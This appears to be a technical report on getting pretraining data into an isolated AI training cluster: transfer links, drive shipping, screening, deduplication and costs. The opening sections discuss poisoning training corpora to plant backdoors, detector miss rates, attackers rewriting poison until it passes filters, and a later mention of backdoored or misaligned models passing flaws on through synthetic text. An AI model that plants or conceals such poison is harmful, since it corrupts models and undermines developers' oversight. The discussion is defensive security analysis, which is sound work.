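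Sampling works much better on documents that a detector has already flagged. If the detector flags 1 million documents, including all 250 poisoned ones, ten reviewers reading a total of 24,000 would come across about six poisoned documents. They could then search the corpus for similar ones. This depends on the detector catching most of the poisoned documents and the reviewers recognizing the ones they read.

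Current text detectors often miss poisoned examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. Most of the filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed the majority. Several flagged 2% of all the examples. At that rate, reviewers would have to check 200 million documents in a corpus of 10 billion.

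Results for multimodal data are better. The filter in *TraceGuard* (2026) caught at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 test datasets, while three older filters averaged 47%, 37% and 7%. But if a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 of them in the corpus can plant 2,500.

An attacker's ability to plant that many depends on how much of the web they can write on. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated this for public comments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, using a simulation to avoid posting on real sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. About 72% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the usual filters, so a planted comment would get through on about 0.13% of crawled pages.

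At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into a corpus takes about 190,000 attempts on random pages. An attacker who targets only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300, assuming the site accepts the comment and the crawler visits the page. A detector that catches 99% of the poison would raise the 6,300 to 630,000. Graf and colleagues consider up to a million pages feasible with automated commenting.

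These calculations assume that each document's chance of being caught is independent of the others, which is probably wrong. One attacker's documents tend to resemble each other, so a detector is likely to catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An attacker who can run the detector will keep rewriting the poisoned documents until they pass. A developer should therefore keep at least some of its detectors secret, which is easier if it runs them in a closed staging area than if it relies on published filters.

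### What screening can still catch

Crudely poisoned documents are easy to find. The random tokens in Souly and colleagues' documents look nothing like natural language, so a program that scores how predictable a text is should flag them. Chat transcripts with planted answers also have a recognizable format. Graf and colleagues found that having a language model rewrite web documents, as some developers do to make synthetic data, removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

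The most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' tests was ordinary prose, such as a note in a software project stating that a certain file path requires a certain command. It worked far better than imitation chat transcripts, which succeeded on 3.2% of prompts containing the file path. Each of these notes could pass for real documentation, and Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch almost all of them.

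Still, all of the notes have to teach the same association, so a program could list every command in the corpus that downloads and runs a script, group the commands by web address, and flag any unfamiliar address that appears on hundreds of unrelated sites. Nobody appears to have tested this at corpus scale, and it wouldn't help against false claims or subtly insecure code, which have no fixed string to count.

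Recording where each document came from also lets a developer give less weight to anonymous comments, or strip them out during extraction, and look more closely at pages that changed shortly before a crawl.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favors the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the documents first and the defender can inspect them later. To use this advantage, a developer has to keep a searchable copy of the corpus outside the isolated environment. When someone discovers a new trigger, staff can search that copy and send in a signed list of a few kilobytes naming the documents to remove. A model that has already trained on those documents is harder to fix. In Souly and colleagues' tests, further training on clean data weakened the backdoor only slowly, so the developer might have to return to a checkpoint saved before the model saw them.

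## Transfer times compared

A 10 Gb/s one-way link can carry the tokenized text for a frontier model in about two days but would need more than four months for a raw crawl. Drives take at least three days to deliver anything, so they make sense mainly for large payloads and slow links.

The link times below assume that usable data arrives at 70% of the line rate. A well-tuned link should sustain about 80% while it runs, but over several weeks some time is lost to resending missing files, maintenance and faults. The version of lidi that crabedefrance documents adds 10% repair data by default, which together with packet headers limits goodput to about 86%. Story and den Besten reached only 62% with their fastest lidi setting that never failed, and at that rate every link time in the table would be 13% longer.

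The drive times include two days in transit and one day for packing, sealing and inspection. Staff copy the data at each end at either 3 GB/s, using ten hard drives at once, or 12.5 GB/s, using 42 hard drives or five of the largest SSDs at once. The times in the table exclude screening.

| Route | Tokenized text (160 TB) | Multimodal set (3 PB) | Raw crawl (10 PB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s link | 21 days | 1.1 years | 3.6 years |
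| 10 Gb/s link | 2.1 days | 40 days | 132 days |
| 100 Gb/s link | 5 hours | 4.0 days | 13 days |
| Drives, copied at 3 GB/s | 4.2 days | 26 days | 80 days |
| Drives, copied at 12.5 GB/s | 3.3 days | 8.6 days | 21.5 days |
| Drives at 12.5 GB/s, in ten batches | 3.2 days | 6.1 days | 13 days |

Sending the raw crawl in ten batches, so that writing and reading overlap, brings the total level with a 100 Gb/s link.

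Ten petabytes may be far too low for the raw data behind a frontier model. In *LLM training without a parallel file system*, Lockwood (2025) estimates hundreds or thousands of petabytes, including images and video, before preparation shrinks the data by a factor of 10 to 1,000. He gives no breakdown, but he was working on one of the world's largest supercomputers at the time. A 100 Gb/s link would take 132 days to move 100 PB and 3.6 years to move 1,000 PB. The figure for tokenized text is more likely to be too high, since Lockwood estimates in *Storage for LLM training* that leading text models need only dozens of terabytes.

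### When shipping beats a link

A link with goodput R delivers a volume V in time V / R. Shipping takes L + V / S, where L is the fixed transport delay and S is the effective rate of writing the drives and then reading them. If staff write at rate w and read at rate r, then 1/S = 1/w + 1/r. When the two rates are equal, S is half of either one.

Setting the two times equal gives the volume above which shipping is faster:

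V = L × R / (1 − R/S)

With a 100 Gb/s link, the network transfer rate R is 8.75 GB/s. If the shipping delay L is three days and copying takes no time, shipping is faster above 2.3 PB. If the combined copy rate S is 10 GB/s, which requires storage that runs at 20 GB/s at both ends, shipping is faster only above 18 PB.

People who compare a van full of drives with a network usually make a calculation like the 2.3 PB one, which counts the journey but not the copying. A link reads data at one end while writing it at the other, but staff who ship drives have to finish writing before the drives leave and can only start reading after they arrive. Shipping in one batch therefore needs storage twice as fast as the link just to offset the extra copying, and even faster storage to make up for any of the three days.

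The break-even volume is also very sensitive to small changes in speed when R and S are close. If S falls from 10 to 9 GB/s, the break-even volume rises from 18 PB to 82 PB. A developer can't measure drive speeds that precisely in advance, so in this range the formula mostly shows that the two methods take about the same time.

When R is greater than S, the formula gives a negative volume, so shipping is never faster. The link delivers data faster than staff can write and read it, and shipping also adds the transport delay.

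| Copying speed at each end | S | 1 Gb/s link | 10 Gb/s link | 100 Gb/s link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | unlimited | 23 TB | 227 TB | 2.3 PB |
| 20 GB/s | 10 GB/s | 23 TB | 249 TB | 18 PB |
| 12.5 GB/s | 6.25 GB/s | 23 TB | 264 TB | never |
| 3 GB/s | 1.5 GB/s | 24 TB | 544 TB | never |

Copying speed hardly affects the comparison with a 1 Gb/s link, because the link is so much slower than any reasonable set of drives. Shipping is slower than a 10 Gb/s link for the tokenized text but faster for the other two payloads at either copying speed in the main table.

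The "never" entries assume that staff send everything in one shipment and copy it at both ends. With ten batches copied at 12.5 GB/s, shipping is faster than a 100 Gb/s link above about 10 PB. The threshold falls to about 7.6 PB if staff plug the delivered drives in as cluster storage and skip the second copy, or if a supplier delivers a licensed collection already on drives.

The Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia carried 80 TB of data, which Huang and Lin describe as spreadsheets, images and video clips. That was far above the threshold at which flying becomes faster than sending the data over a network. If the alternative was a 100 Mb/s connection with 70% goodput, the threshold was about 2.3 TB.

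### Training reads text slowly

The cluster doesn't need the whole corpus on the first day. Training on 40 trillion tokens over 90 days, at four bytes per token, means reading

160 × 10^12 bytes / 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 21 MB/s

At 70% goodput, a 1 Gb/s link delivers 87.5 MB/s, so it could supply data at four times the rate the run needs. Training would then not have to wait the 21 days this link takes to transfer the full payload.

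Published figures for Meta's Llama 3 give a similar result. Lockwood calculates that the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, read about 60 TB of tokens in 54 days, or 13 MB/s for the whole cluster. Each of the 16,000 GPUs processed 3.75 GB in total, or about 800 bytes per second.

Storage guidelines can suggest much higher rates, such as the 156 MB/s per GPU that one NVIDIA reference design allows for text models, according to Lockwood's *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training*. He objects that this is a rate into the GPU's own memory, which is a poor guide to how much data must come from storage. He analyzed 931 training jobs on 22 clusters, each with more than 1,024 GPUs, and found a burst of reads when a job started but no regular bursts afterward. He calls data loading "a trickle at best". His measurements cover only shared storage, so they miss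 anything that GPUs read from drives inside their own servers. Lockwood now works for the storage company VAST Data.

A cluster typically copies its training data onto those local drives once, at the start of a job. Streaming data across the boundary during training would depart from this practice, and it has three requirements.

The team must finish deduplicating, mixing and shuffling the data before sending the first shard, because the model will train on the shards roughly as they arrive. Halfway through, the team can change the mix only in the shards it hasn't yet sent.

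The cluster also needs a buffer in case the link fails. Two weeks of text at 21 MB/s is 25 TB, which would fit on the local drives of a single NVIDIA DGX H100 server. A larger buffer costs little, and the cluster should keep everything it receives anyway so that the team can return to an earlier checkpoint and replay the data.

If the corpus is streamed in during training, screening has to stay ahead of training, at about 5 million tokens per second. If someone discovers poisoned documents during the run, staff can remove them from the shards still waiting outside. But the link has to stay on for 90 days, and malicious software already inside could receive new instructions throughout the run. With a bulk delivery, staff can unplug the link before training starts.

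Reading the 3 PB multimodal set over 90 days requires 386 MB/s, which is more than a 1 Gb/s link can deliver but less than half the goodput of a 10 Gb/s link.

Streaming data in as it is needed is harder for the small experiments that teams run beforehand to compare data mixes. Small models need less computation per token, so they go through data much faster. If a cluster reads 21 MB/s while training a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the same chips would read about 2.1 GB/s while training models that use 1 billion, which is more than a 10 Gb/s link can deliver. The experiments also reuse the same documents in different proportions, so it makes more sense to transfer the full pool before they begin. Streaming suits a single long run whose mix the team has already settled.

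### The slowest stage

Crossing the boundary is only one stage of the transfer. In the table, a developer downloads the 10 PB raw crawl, prepares the text outside the isolated environment, and delivers 40 trillion tokens, some of them from other sources. Screening uses the rates worked out earlier, with 560 AI chips running an 8-billion-parameter model over every document. Reviewers then spend one minute on each of the 0.01% of documents that the model flags.

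| Stage | Amount | Assumed capacity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | 10 PB | 100 Gb/s internet connection | 13 days |
| Automated screening | 40 trillion tokens | 560 chips | 33 days |
| Human review | 4.8 million documents | 100 reviewers | 20 weeks |
| Crossing the boundary | 160 TB | 10 Gb/s link | 2.1 days |
| Copying to local drives | 160 TB | 12.5 GB/s | 4 hours |

Preparation is missing from the table because its duration depends on how many processors the developer assigns to it.

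On these assumptions, human review takes about 65 times as long as the crossing. Replacing the 10 Gb/s link with a 100 Gb/s one would save less than two days. A developer that wants its text sooner would gain more by spending the money on better detectors, which flag fewer harmless documents, or on more reviewers. Spreading the checks over a 90-day run would also help, since about 210 chips and 155 reviewers could then keep up.

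Sending the raw crawl across takes 132 days at 10 Gb/s, so the link may well be the slowest stage if screening is light. But screening the whole crawl with a language model would be much more work than screening prepared text. After extraction, the crawls behind Olmo 3 contained 26 times as many documents as the finished web corpus.

The download can also take longer than 13 days. According to Common Crawl (2025), its servers can sustain only a few thousand requests per second from all users combined, and it has limited users' request rates since November 2023. In July 2025, someone trying to make 100,000 requests per second overloaded the service for everyone.

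Downloading whole files avoids most of this trouble. The 100,000 WARC files that Paris and colleagues list for August 2026 average 0.93 GB each, so a developer could download 10 PB in 13 days by starting fewer than ten files per second. At one file per second, the download would take about four months. Requesting pages individually would take billions of requests for a single month's crawl.

### A measured transfer of 8.2 PB

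In 2022, researchers copied a climate archive from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California to two other US national laboratories, Argonne in Illinois and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. All three sites had connections of at least 100 Gb/s. Lacinski, Liming and colleagues (2024), in *Automated, Reliable, and Efficient Continental-Scale Replication of 7.3 Petabytes of Climate Simulation*, describe the project in enough detail to test the estimates here. The archive held 8.2 PB in 29 million files. (The title counts in units of 2^50 bytes.)

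One copy should have taken 11 days at 70% of 100 Gb/s, but the project took 77 days. Livermore's file system could supply only about 1.6 GB/s, an eighth of the line rate, so reading the archive once would take at least 58 days. The team avoided reading it twice by sending each dataset to one laboratory and copying it from there to the other.

The formula therefore works reasonably well if R is the speed of the slowest component, but badly if R comes from the network's specifications. Even then, the project took a third longer than the minimum. Files with the wrong permissions delayed it, as did an attempt to tune Livermore's file system that made it unstable. A developer planning a first delivery should probably add a similar margin.

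Transfers between Oak Ridge and Argonne, where storage was faster, peaked at about 64 Gb/s. Even that peak was slightly below the 70% assumed here for a 100 Gb/s link. Zettar's 2018 trial, with well-tuned storage, achieved a higher rate.

All of these links were two-way, and the climate project relied on that. Its transfer software, Globus, compared checksums at both ends, resent damaged files, and recovered automatically from 4,086 faults. When Argonne shut down for maintenance, a script detected the shutdown and sent data to Oak Ridge instead. A sender on a one-way diode would not have detected it.

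Still, many of the faults seem to have come from the storage at Livermore. For the largest part of the archive, transfers from Livermore to Argonne averaged 1.84 faults each, compared with 0.20 for transfers from Argonne to Oak Ridge. In an isolated design, the source storage is outside the boundary, so software can retry a failed read as often as necessary before sending the data through the diode.

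Lacinski and colleagues also found that after some failures, resending all the files was generally faster than scanning the files at both sites to find which were missing. This was because Livermore's file system was slow, so it may not apply elsewhere. But it suggests that resending without checking, which a one-way link often requires, isn't always slower than checking first.

### Rough costs

A diode costs the same however much data it carries, but drives have to stay inside the environment, so their cost grows with every delivery. The table assumes $100,000 per 10 Gb/s diode, which some commercial models exceed, and $30 per terabyte for hard drives. It leaves out the cost of servers and staff.

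| Route | 160 TB | 3 PB | 10 PB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 10 Gb/s diode | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Ten 10 Gb/s diodes | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Hard drives, kept inside | $4,800 | $90,000 | $300,000 |
| AWS Snowball export, before shipping | $11,000 | $197,000 | $654,000 |

AWS charges $3,200 for each Snowball job of 101 to 210 TB, including 15 days on site, and $250 for each extra day. For exports, it also charges a fee to take data out of the cloud, which makes up most of the total. The table uses a rate of $0.05 per gigabyte, from AWS's worked example for Seoul, but rates differ in other regions. The appliance gets the data only as far as the staging area, so the developer still has to pay for a diode or drives.

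At these prices, ten diodes become cheaper than drives once they have carried about 33 PB. This comparison slightly overstates the cost of drives, because the developer can reuse them as storage inside the cluster.

The cost of delay matters more than any of the above. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, a 16,000-GPU cluster costs about $770,000 for each day it sits idle. Buying ten diodes instead of one costs an extra $900,000 and delivers the multimodal set 36 days sooner, so each day saved costs about $25,000. That is clearly worthwhile if the cluster would otherwise be idle. For the tokenized text, the same money saves less than two days, at about $470,000 per day saved.

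A late corpus will seldom leave the cluster idle. Lockwood writes that AI developers have no shortage of work for their GPUs, so the delay usually holds up one model while the hardware trains another. This may still be expensive, but the cost depends on competition and release schedules, which are harder to price.

### The first load and the monthly additions

After the first delivery, the developer needs much less transfer capacity. A 1 Gb/s link could transfer even the complete WARC files from one monthly crawl before the next crawl comes out.

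| One month's addition | Size | 1 Gb/s link | 10 Gb/s link | 100 Gb/s link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw WARC files | 93 TB | 12 days | 30 hours | 3 hours |
| Common Crawl's extracted text | 6.4 TB | 20 hours | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| Prepared English text, Olmo 3's average | 0.35 TB | 67 minutes | 7 minutes | 40 seconds |

By the break-even formula, drives would deliver the WARC files in three or four days, compared with 12 over a 1 Gb/s link. But nobody is likely to need those pages urgently, and every shipment uses up more drives and staff time. The link can run unattended and carries up to 227 TB in 30 days. The multimodal set would come closer to that limit if it grew by 5% a month, because the additional 150 TB would take 20 days to transfer.

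A developer that wants the raw crawl inside the environment could therefore ship the first 10 PB on drives and install a 1 Gb/s link for the additions. A developer that sends only prepared text can use a single 10 Gb/s link for both the initial transfer and the additions.

The same distinction applies to the connection that brings data to the staging area. AWS charges for every hour a customer has a dedicated network port, even when no data is moving. A developer that rents a 100 Gb/s port to download its first corpus should switch to a smaller one once the download finishes.

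## Where to deduplicate and filter

Staff inside an isolated environment can't recover a document that a filter outside has removed, but they can still delete documents that it let through. For text, this suggests doing most of the deduplication and filtering outside, where it costs less, with looser filters than the developer ultimately intends to use, and leaving the final selection to staff inside.

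### Finding copies

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found exact copies with a 128-bit hash of each document's text. The hashes of all 38.8 billion filtered documents take up about 620 GB, which fits in the memory of one large server. Removing copies within each crawl eliminated 24% of the documents, and then removing them across all 104 crawls eliminated another 43% of the original total. Nearly two-thirds of the copies were therefore found only by comparing different crawls.

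A page that prints today's date has a different hash from yesterday's version, so finding near-copies like this takes MinHash. Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FOLD*, break the procedure into four steps:

1. Split each document into overlapping runs of a few words.
2. Apply a hash function to every run and keep only the smallest result. Repeat this with 112 different functions to get a signature of 112 values. For any one function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals their overlap, the share of runs they have in common.
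3. Cut the signature into bands of several values each. Two documents become candidates if they agree on every value in at least one band.
4. Compare the candidates more carefully and remove those whose overlap exceeds a threshold.

If two documents have overlap J, and the signature has B bands of R values, the chance that they become candidates is

P = 1 − (1 − J^R)^B

The table compares two settings. *MoganBert-TR* (Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay, 2026) used 14 bands of 8 for a Turkish corpus, and Ettinger and colleagues used 26 bands of 11.

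| Overlap | 14 bands of 8 | 26 bands of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 90% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Banding greatly reduces the number of comparisons. Bore and colleagues took five days to compare every pair among 3 million documents. A standard MinHash program took two hours and found 92% of the near-copies. Olmo 3's finished web corpus has 9.7 billion documents, which makes about 10 million times as many pairs.

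Even with banding, Ettinger and colleagues split their documents into 32 shards and looked for near-copies only within each shard. If the split was random, two near-copies had a 1-in-32 chance of landing in the same shard. A news story copied onto thousands of sites would shrink to about 32 copies, one per shard, but when a document had only one near-copy, both would usually survive.

Neither method finds a passage that recurs in otherwise different documents. For that, developers build a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the text that follows it, so that repeated passages are next to each other. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, used this technique to find a drop-down menu of month names that occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl. At five bytes per position, the list for Olmo 3's 42 TB of text would need 210 TB, and Ettinger and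 colleagues split the job into more than 50 shards.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

Simple rules do most of the filtering. In Ettinger and colleagues' pipeline, limits on document length removed 40% of all documents, and rules about symbols and letters removed another 22%. Checking for repetition within a document removed 13% but took almost a third of the processing time. The rules give the same result in any order, so a developer can save time by running the slow ones last, when fewer documents remain.

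Small changes to the text before filtering can greatly affect how many documents pass. *Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of European Portuguese prepared from a national web archive. In a test on one collection, deleting very short lines and repeated lines before running the filtering rules let 19% more documents pass. The rules had been rejecting good articles because of the menus around them.

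Rules can't detect text that is grammatical but worthless, such as gambling advertisements, so developers train classifiers to find it. Yılmaz and colleagues first adapted BERT, a small language model often used for classification, which processed 96.5 documents per second. They then trained fastText, a much simpler classifier based on the words in a text, to reproduce 480,000 of BERT's labels. It processed about 8,880 documents per second. At those speeds, one copy of BERT would take 3.2 years to classify Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents, and one copy of fastText would take 13 days. The two classifiers gave the same label to 94.4% of documents. If that rate held for Olmo 3, their labels would differ on more than 500 million documents.

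Li and colleagues use classifiers sparingly, because a classifier can pick up the biases of the model that labeled its training examples.

Some developers now filter with full language models. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes how JD.com adapted Alibaba's Qwen models to delete advertisements and menus line by line and to score documents on accuracy, coherence and depth. For code, a 32-billion-parameter judge model scored each training example ten times, and JD.com kept the lowest score. It then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict that score with about a hundredth of the computation.

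### What the processing costs

The table estimates the cost of preparing Olmo 3's web data, starting from about 7.1 PB of raw crawl. Vinagre and colleagues took three weeks to extract text from 411 TB on one 64-core server. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) reports removing near-copies from 2.5 billion documents in about five hours on eight servers. The table assumes that the time for each job grows in proportion to the amount of data. It prices every server at $11 per hour, roughly what Ettinger and colleagues paid, and AI chips at $2 per hour.

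| Step | Amount of data | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 7.1 PB | 8,700 server-hours | $96,000 |
| Rules and small classifiers | 252.6 billion documents | 1,030 server-hours | $11,300 |
| Near-copy removal | 12.8 billion documents | 205 server-hours | $2,200 |
| Filter with 3 billion parameters | 9.7 billion documents | 34,000 chip-hours | $68,000 |

Only the second row is a reported total. The others could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and substring removal would add to the cost. The sum of about $180,000 is still small next to the $2.75 million that Ettinger and colleagues calculate for training their largest model. Running the language-model filter before deduplication would quadruple the filter's cost, because it would have to process 38.8 billion documents.

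### Why most of the work belongs outside

These costs are low partly because the developer can rent servers. Extracting the text in a week would take 52 servers, which it could then return. Inside the isolated environment, the developer would have to buy the servers, inspect them, house them in a building that meets the physical standard, and approve all the code they run. The servers would then be mostly idle until the next large delivery.

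A developer working outside can also process data where it is already stored. Vinagre and colleagues installed their server at the Portuguese web archive and finished about 20 times faster than they would have through its public interface. They reduced 411 TB to 41 billion tokens, which take up about 160 GB at four bytes each. Yılmaz and colleagues used Common Crawl's index to find Turkish pages and downloaded only the parts of the files that contained them. Both methods require a connection to the source, so an isolated cluster can't use them.

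Extracting text outside the isolated environment is also safer. Web pages and PDFs have complicated formats, and most come from strangers. A bug in a program that reads them can let a specially crafted file take control of the computer. Outside, the developer can run these programs on disposable machines that hold nothing valuable, and pass on only the text. If the developer extracts text inside, a successful attack compromises a machine on the same network as the weights, where the attacker could sabotage training.

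Finally, preparing data outside leaves much less to screen, which probably saves more time than the smaller transfer does.

### Recipes keep changing

The main argument for deduplicating and filtering inside the isolated environment is that developers seldom get the data right the first time. Ettinger and colleagues write that they refined their sources throughout development and chose the proportions of their training mix in three rounds.

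In each round, the team trained a set of 30-million-parameter models, about five times as many as there were categories of data. Each model was trained on 3 billion tokens, with the categories mixed in different proportions. The team then fitted a statistical model that predicted test results from the proportions, and searched for the best mix. They ran the first round on another project's web corpus because their own wasn't ready.

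For 24 categories, this means about 120 small models, which need only about 45 chip-hours in total if the chips run efficiently. A developer could do that outside the isolated environment. Later tests are harder to move outside because they use models closer to the one the developer is trying to protect.

Staff inside the cluster can change the mix as often as they want without new documents, as long as the cluster already has the full pool. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pool into 480 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 20 quality levels, and then decided how often to repeat each group. If the developer sends a two-byte group label with each of 9.7 billion documents so that staff can do the same, the labels add 19 GB.

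The same approach works for deduplication. *K2-V2* treats the number of years a page has stayed online as a sign of quality, and Ettinger and colleagues note that widely copied documents tend to be slightly better. Deleting the copies destroys this information unless someone counts them first. Storing a four-byte count for each document adds another 39 GB.

Staff can apply a stricter filter to the documents they already have, but if a filter was too strict, someone outside has to find the missing documents, screen them and send them. The extra 19% that Vinagre and colleagues recovered would have required a new delivery. Switching to a better text extractor would require an even larger one, because it changes almost every document.

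The Chinese company that flew its training data to Malaysia faced an extreme version of this problem. Its engineers prepared for more than eight weeks because, according to Huang and Lin, they knew major changes would be hard once the data had left the country. Some of that work would have been necessary anywhere, but a developer with a permanent link can be less careful if it keeps the raw data outside and can send corrections within a day or two.

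### Secret recipes and protected models

A developer may also want to hide how it prepares its data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), includes new methods of cleaning and curating data, and pipelines for generating synthetic data, among the techniques a developer might need to protect. It does not include raw datasets. This distinction fits pretraining corpora, since anyone can download Common Crawl, but a competitor would learn a lot from seeing which tenth of it a leading laboratory keeps.

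Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that small, simple ideas are the hardest to protect because one person can memorize them. A recipe for mixing data is small, since the 480 repetition rates for a pool like Olmo 3's would fit on one sheet of paper.

Much of a typical pipeline is already public, so running MinHash or a published list of filtering rules outside the isolated environment reveals almost nothing. The valuable parts are more likely to be the examples used to train the quality classifier, the score a document needs to pass, the proportions of the final data mix, and the prompts for models that rewrite text. These come late in the process, so a developer can keep them inside without bringing in the raw crawl.

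A filter developed inside the isolated environment also has to be used there, because running it on next month's crawl outside would require moving it out across the boundary. A scoring model with 3 billion parameters is 6 GB and would take 13 hours to transfer at 1 megabit per second. If a protected model labeled the scorer's training data, the scorer also contains some information from that model.

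This matters most if the protected model is the best filter available. But JD.com built its filters on public Qwen models, and the K2 Team generated questions and answers with a public model from Mistral. A frontier developer could also filter outside the isolated environment with public models, or with an older model of its own that it no longer needs to protect as strictly. It is unclear how much worse these models would filter than the protected one.

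Another option, suggested by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' strictest security level, is to give the data team its own isolated facility. Nobody could work on both the data and training teams at the same time, and information would pass between the two teams on removable drives, with two people present. This would protect the recipe without filling the training cluster with web pages, but it would slow the exchange between the teams. In the RAND example, a data researcher who wants to know how a training technique depends on the data mix receives only a sanitized summary. Ettinger and colleagues relied on much closer feedback.

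### Changes made after filtering

Each step a developer runs outside the isolated environment gives an attacker another chance to interfere. If someone alters a document after it passes the filters, the altered version goes into the signed manifest and across the boundary. Final screening should therefore come after the last processing step.

Screening can't detect missing documents. An attacker who controlled the deduplication program could delete every document about some topic, and each remaining document would still look fine. To guard against this, a developer could run the pipeline twice, on machines that different people manage, and compare the hashes of the results. At the prices above, a second run of the rules and near-copy removal costs less than $14,000.

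The comparison works only if two honest runs give identical results. Yang and colleagues' program always keeps the document that comes first by file name and row number, and it produced an identical index after they interrupted and restarted it. Ettinger and colleagues kept an arbitrary copy from each set of exact duplicates. The text is the same whichever copy is kept, but the web address and date can differ, so two runs could produce different files.

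Deduplication rules can also help an attacker directly. Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recent document from each group of near-copies. Under this rule, an attacker could republish a popular 600-word article with extra text at the end, and the program would keep the altered version and delete the original. With a threshold of 0.8, the attacker could add about 150 words (600 / 0.8 = 750) before the program stopped treating the two as copies. Keeping the oldest copy prevents this, but then genuine corrections and updates never replace the first version.

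### Text that models write

Text that models write or rephrase inside the cluster doesn't have to cross the boundary, and developers already use a lot of synthetic text. About 58% of the 100 billion tokens that Ettinger and colleagues used for the stage after pretraining came from sources they label synthetic.

Generating text inside the isolated environment saves little transfer time. The K2 Team's 950 billion words of generated text and source documents would take up about 5 TB as tokens, which a 10 Gb/s link can carry in less than two hours. A developer would generate text inside to keep its instructions secret or to use a protected model.

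Some synthetic text still has to come from outside the cluster. For example, Ettinger and colleagues used worked solutions from Google's Gemini, which other developers can't run in their own clusters because Google doesn't release its weights.

Text generated inside the environment also isn't screened in the staging area. If the model that writes it has a backdoor or is misaligned, the text could pass the problem on to the next model trained on it. Rewritten text can also be repetitive or bad. JD.com compares rewritten code with the examples it started from and with the original files to find copies, then applies the same rules and scoring as for other code. A developer that generates text inside therefore needs its filters and deduplication software there too, even if it prepares all its web data outside.

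### Copies in later deliveries

Most pages in a new crawl repeat earlier ones, but if the link is one-way, nobody outside can check what the cluster already holds. The developer therefore has to keep its own index of everything it has sent.

Storing 112 MinHash values of 8 bytes each takes 896 bytes per document, or 8.7 TB for 9.7 billion documents. Yang and colleagues keep only one 8-byte hash per band. With 16 bands, that is 128 bytes per document, or 1.2 TB in total, which fits on a single drive. A conventional in-memory index took 6.5 KB per document in their tests, so it would need 63 TB of memory for the same corpus.

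The smaller index can't measure how similar two documents are, so Yang and colleagues treat any two that share a band as copies. Unrelated bands can also have the same hash by chance, but their formula implies that such matches would wrongly remove fewer than 100 of 9.7 billion documents.

Checking and adding a billion documents in 40 batches took 1.75 hours, not counting the time to compute the hashes. Yang and colleagues work for the AI company Zyphra, which has used the system on more than 30 billion documents. Bore and colleagues propose indexing documents with a graph that links similar ones. Their index was up to eight times as fast as the methods they compared it with, but they tested it on only 30 million documents. Yang and colleagues found that a similar graph exceeded their 900 GiB memory limit before reaching 450 million documents.

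An outside index records what the developer sent, which may differ from what arrived. If a 1 GB file with 230,000 documents is damaged on the way and nobody outside finds out, the index will reject every later copy of those documents, and the cluster will never get them. Staff should add a delivery to the index only after they have dealt with the list of missing files.

A similar problem comes up when a license expires and the developer has to withdraw a collection. Yang and colleagues' index labels each hash with the delivery it came from. Removing a recent delivery took 2 milliseconds, and removing one that the software had merged with many others took about six minutes. But removing a delivery doesn't bring back documents that the developer rejected earlier because they matched the withdrawn ones. To recover those, the developer has to keep rejected documents outside the isolated environment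 and check them again.

The developer could avoid an outside index by removing only the duplicates within each batch before sending it, then comparing batches inside. For Olmo 3, that would have left 29 billion documents to send after exact deduplication instead of 12.8 billion. As compressed text, they would take up about 48 TB instead of 21 TB, adding less than nine hours on a 10 Gb/s link. Screening would also grow by a factor of 2.3, which is a much better reason to keep the index outside.

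Processing batches separately can leave a lot of text that later filtering and deduplication across batches would remove. For the Portuguese corpus, Vinagre and colleagues first removed near-copies within each of 71 collections, which left 148 million documents and 176 billion tokens. They then applied a quality classifier and removed near-copies across all the collections, which left 25 million documents and 41 billion tokens, a 77% drop in tokens.

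They attribute the drop to overlap between collections, but the figure also includes documents the classifier removed. Another passage in their paper seems to imply that the classifier kept the best 57% of documents, or about 84 million. If so, comparing the collections removed about 70% of what was left. A news archive that revisits the same sites every day has unusually many copies, so the effect will probably be smaller for other developers.

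### Three arrangements compared

The table compares three ways of dividing the work, using Olmo 3's web data because its size is known at most stages. The middle column assumes that looser rules let through twice as many documents as Olmo 3's did, and that exact deduplication then removes the same share of them. Documents and compressed text have the same average size as before. Transfer times are for a 10 Gb/s link at 70% of its line rate. Screening again uses 560 chips, and people review 0.01% of the documents at one per minute.

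| | Everything outside | Light filtering and exact deduplication outside, the rest inside | Raw data inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume moved | 14 TB | 42 TB | 7.1 PB |
| Transfer time | 4 hours | 13 hours | 94 days |
| Documents to screen | 9.7 billion | 26 billion | 253 billion |
| Automated screening | 1 week | 2.6 weeks | 25 weeks |
| Human review | 400 person-weeks | 1,100 person-weeks | 10,500 person-weeks |
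| Secrets exposed outside | filters, thresholds and quality scores, plus the mix if staff choose it there | choice of sources and a few common rules | choice of sources |
| Changing the mix | free if the full pool is inside | free | free |
| Loosening a strict filter | new delivery | free, within what the light rules let through | free |
| Changing the text extractor | new 14 TB delivery | new 42 TB delivery | 8,700 server-hours inside |

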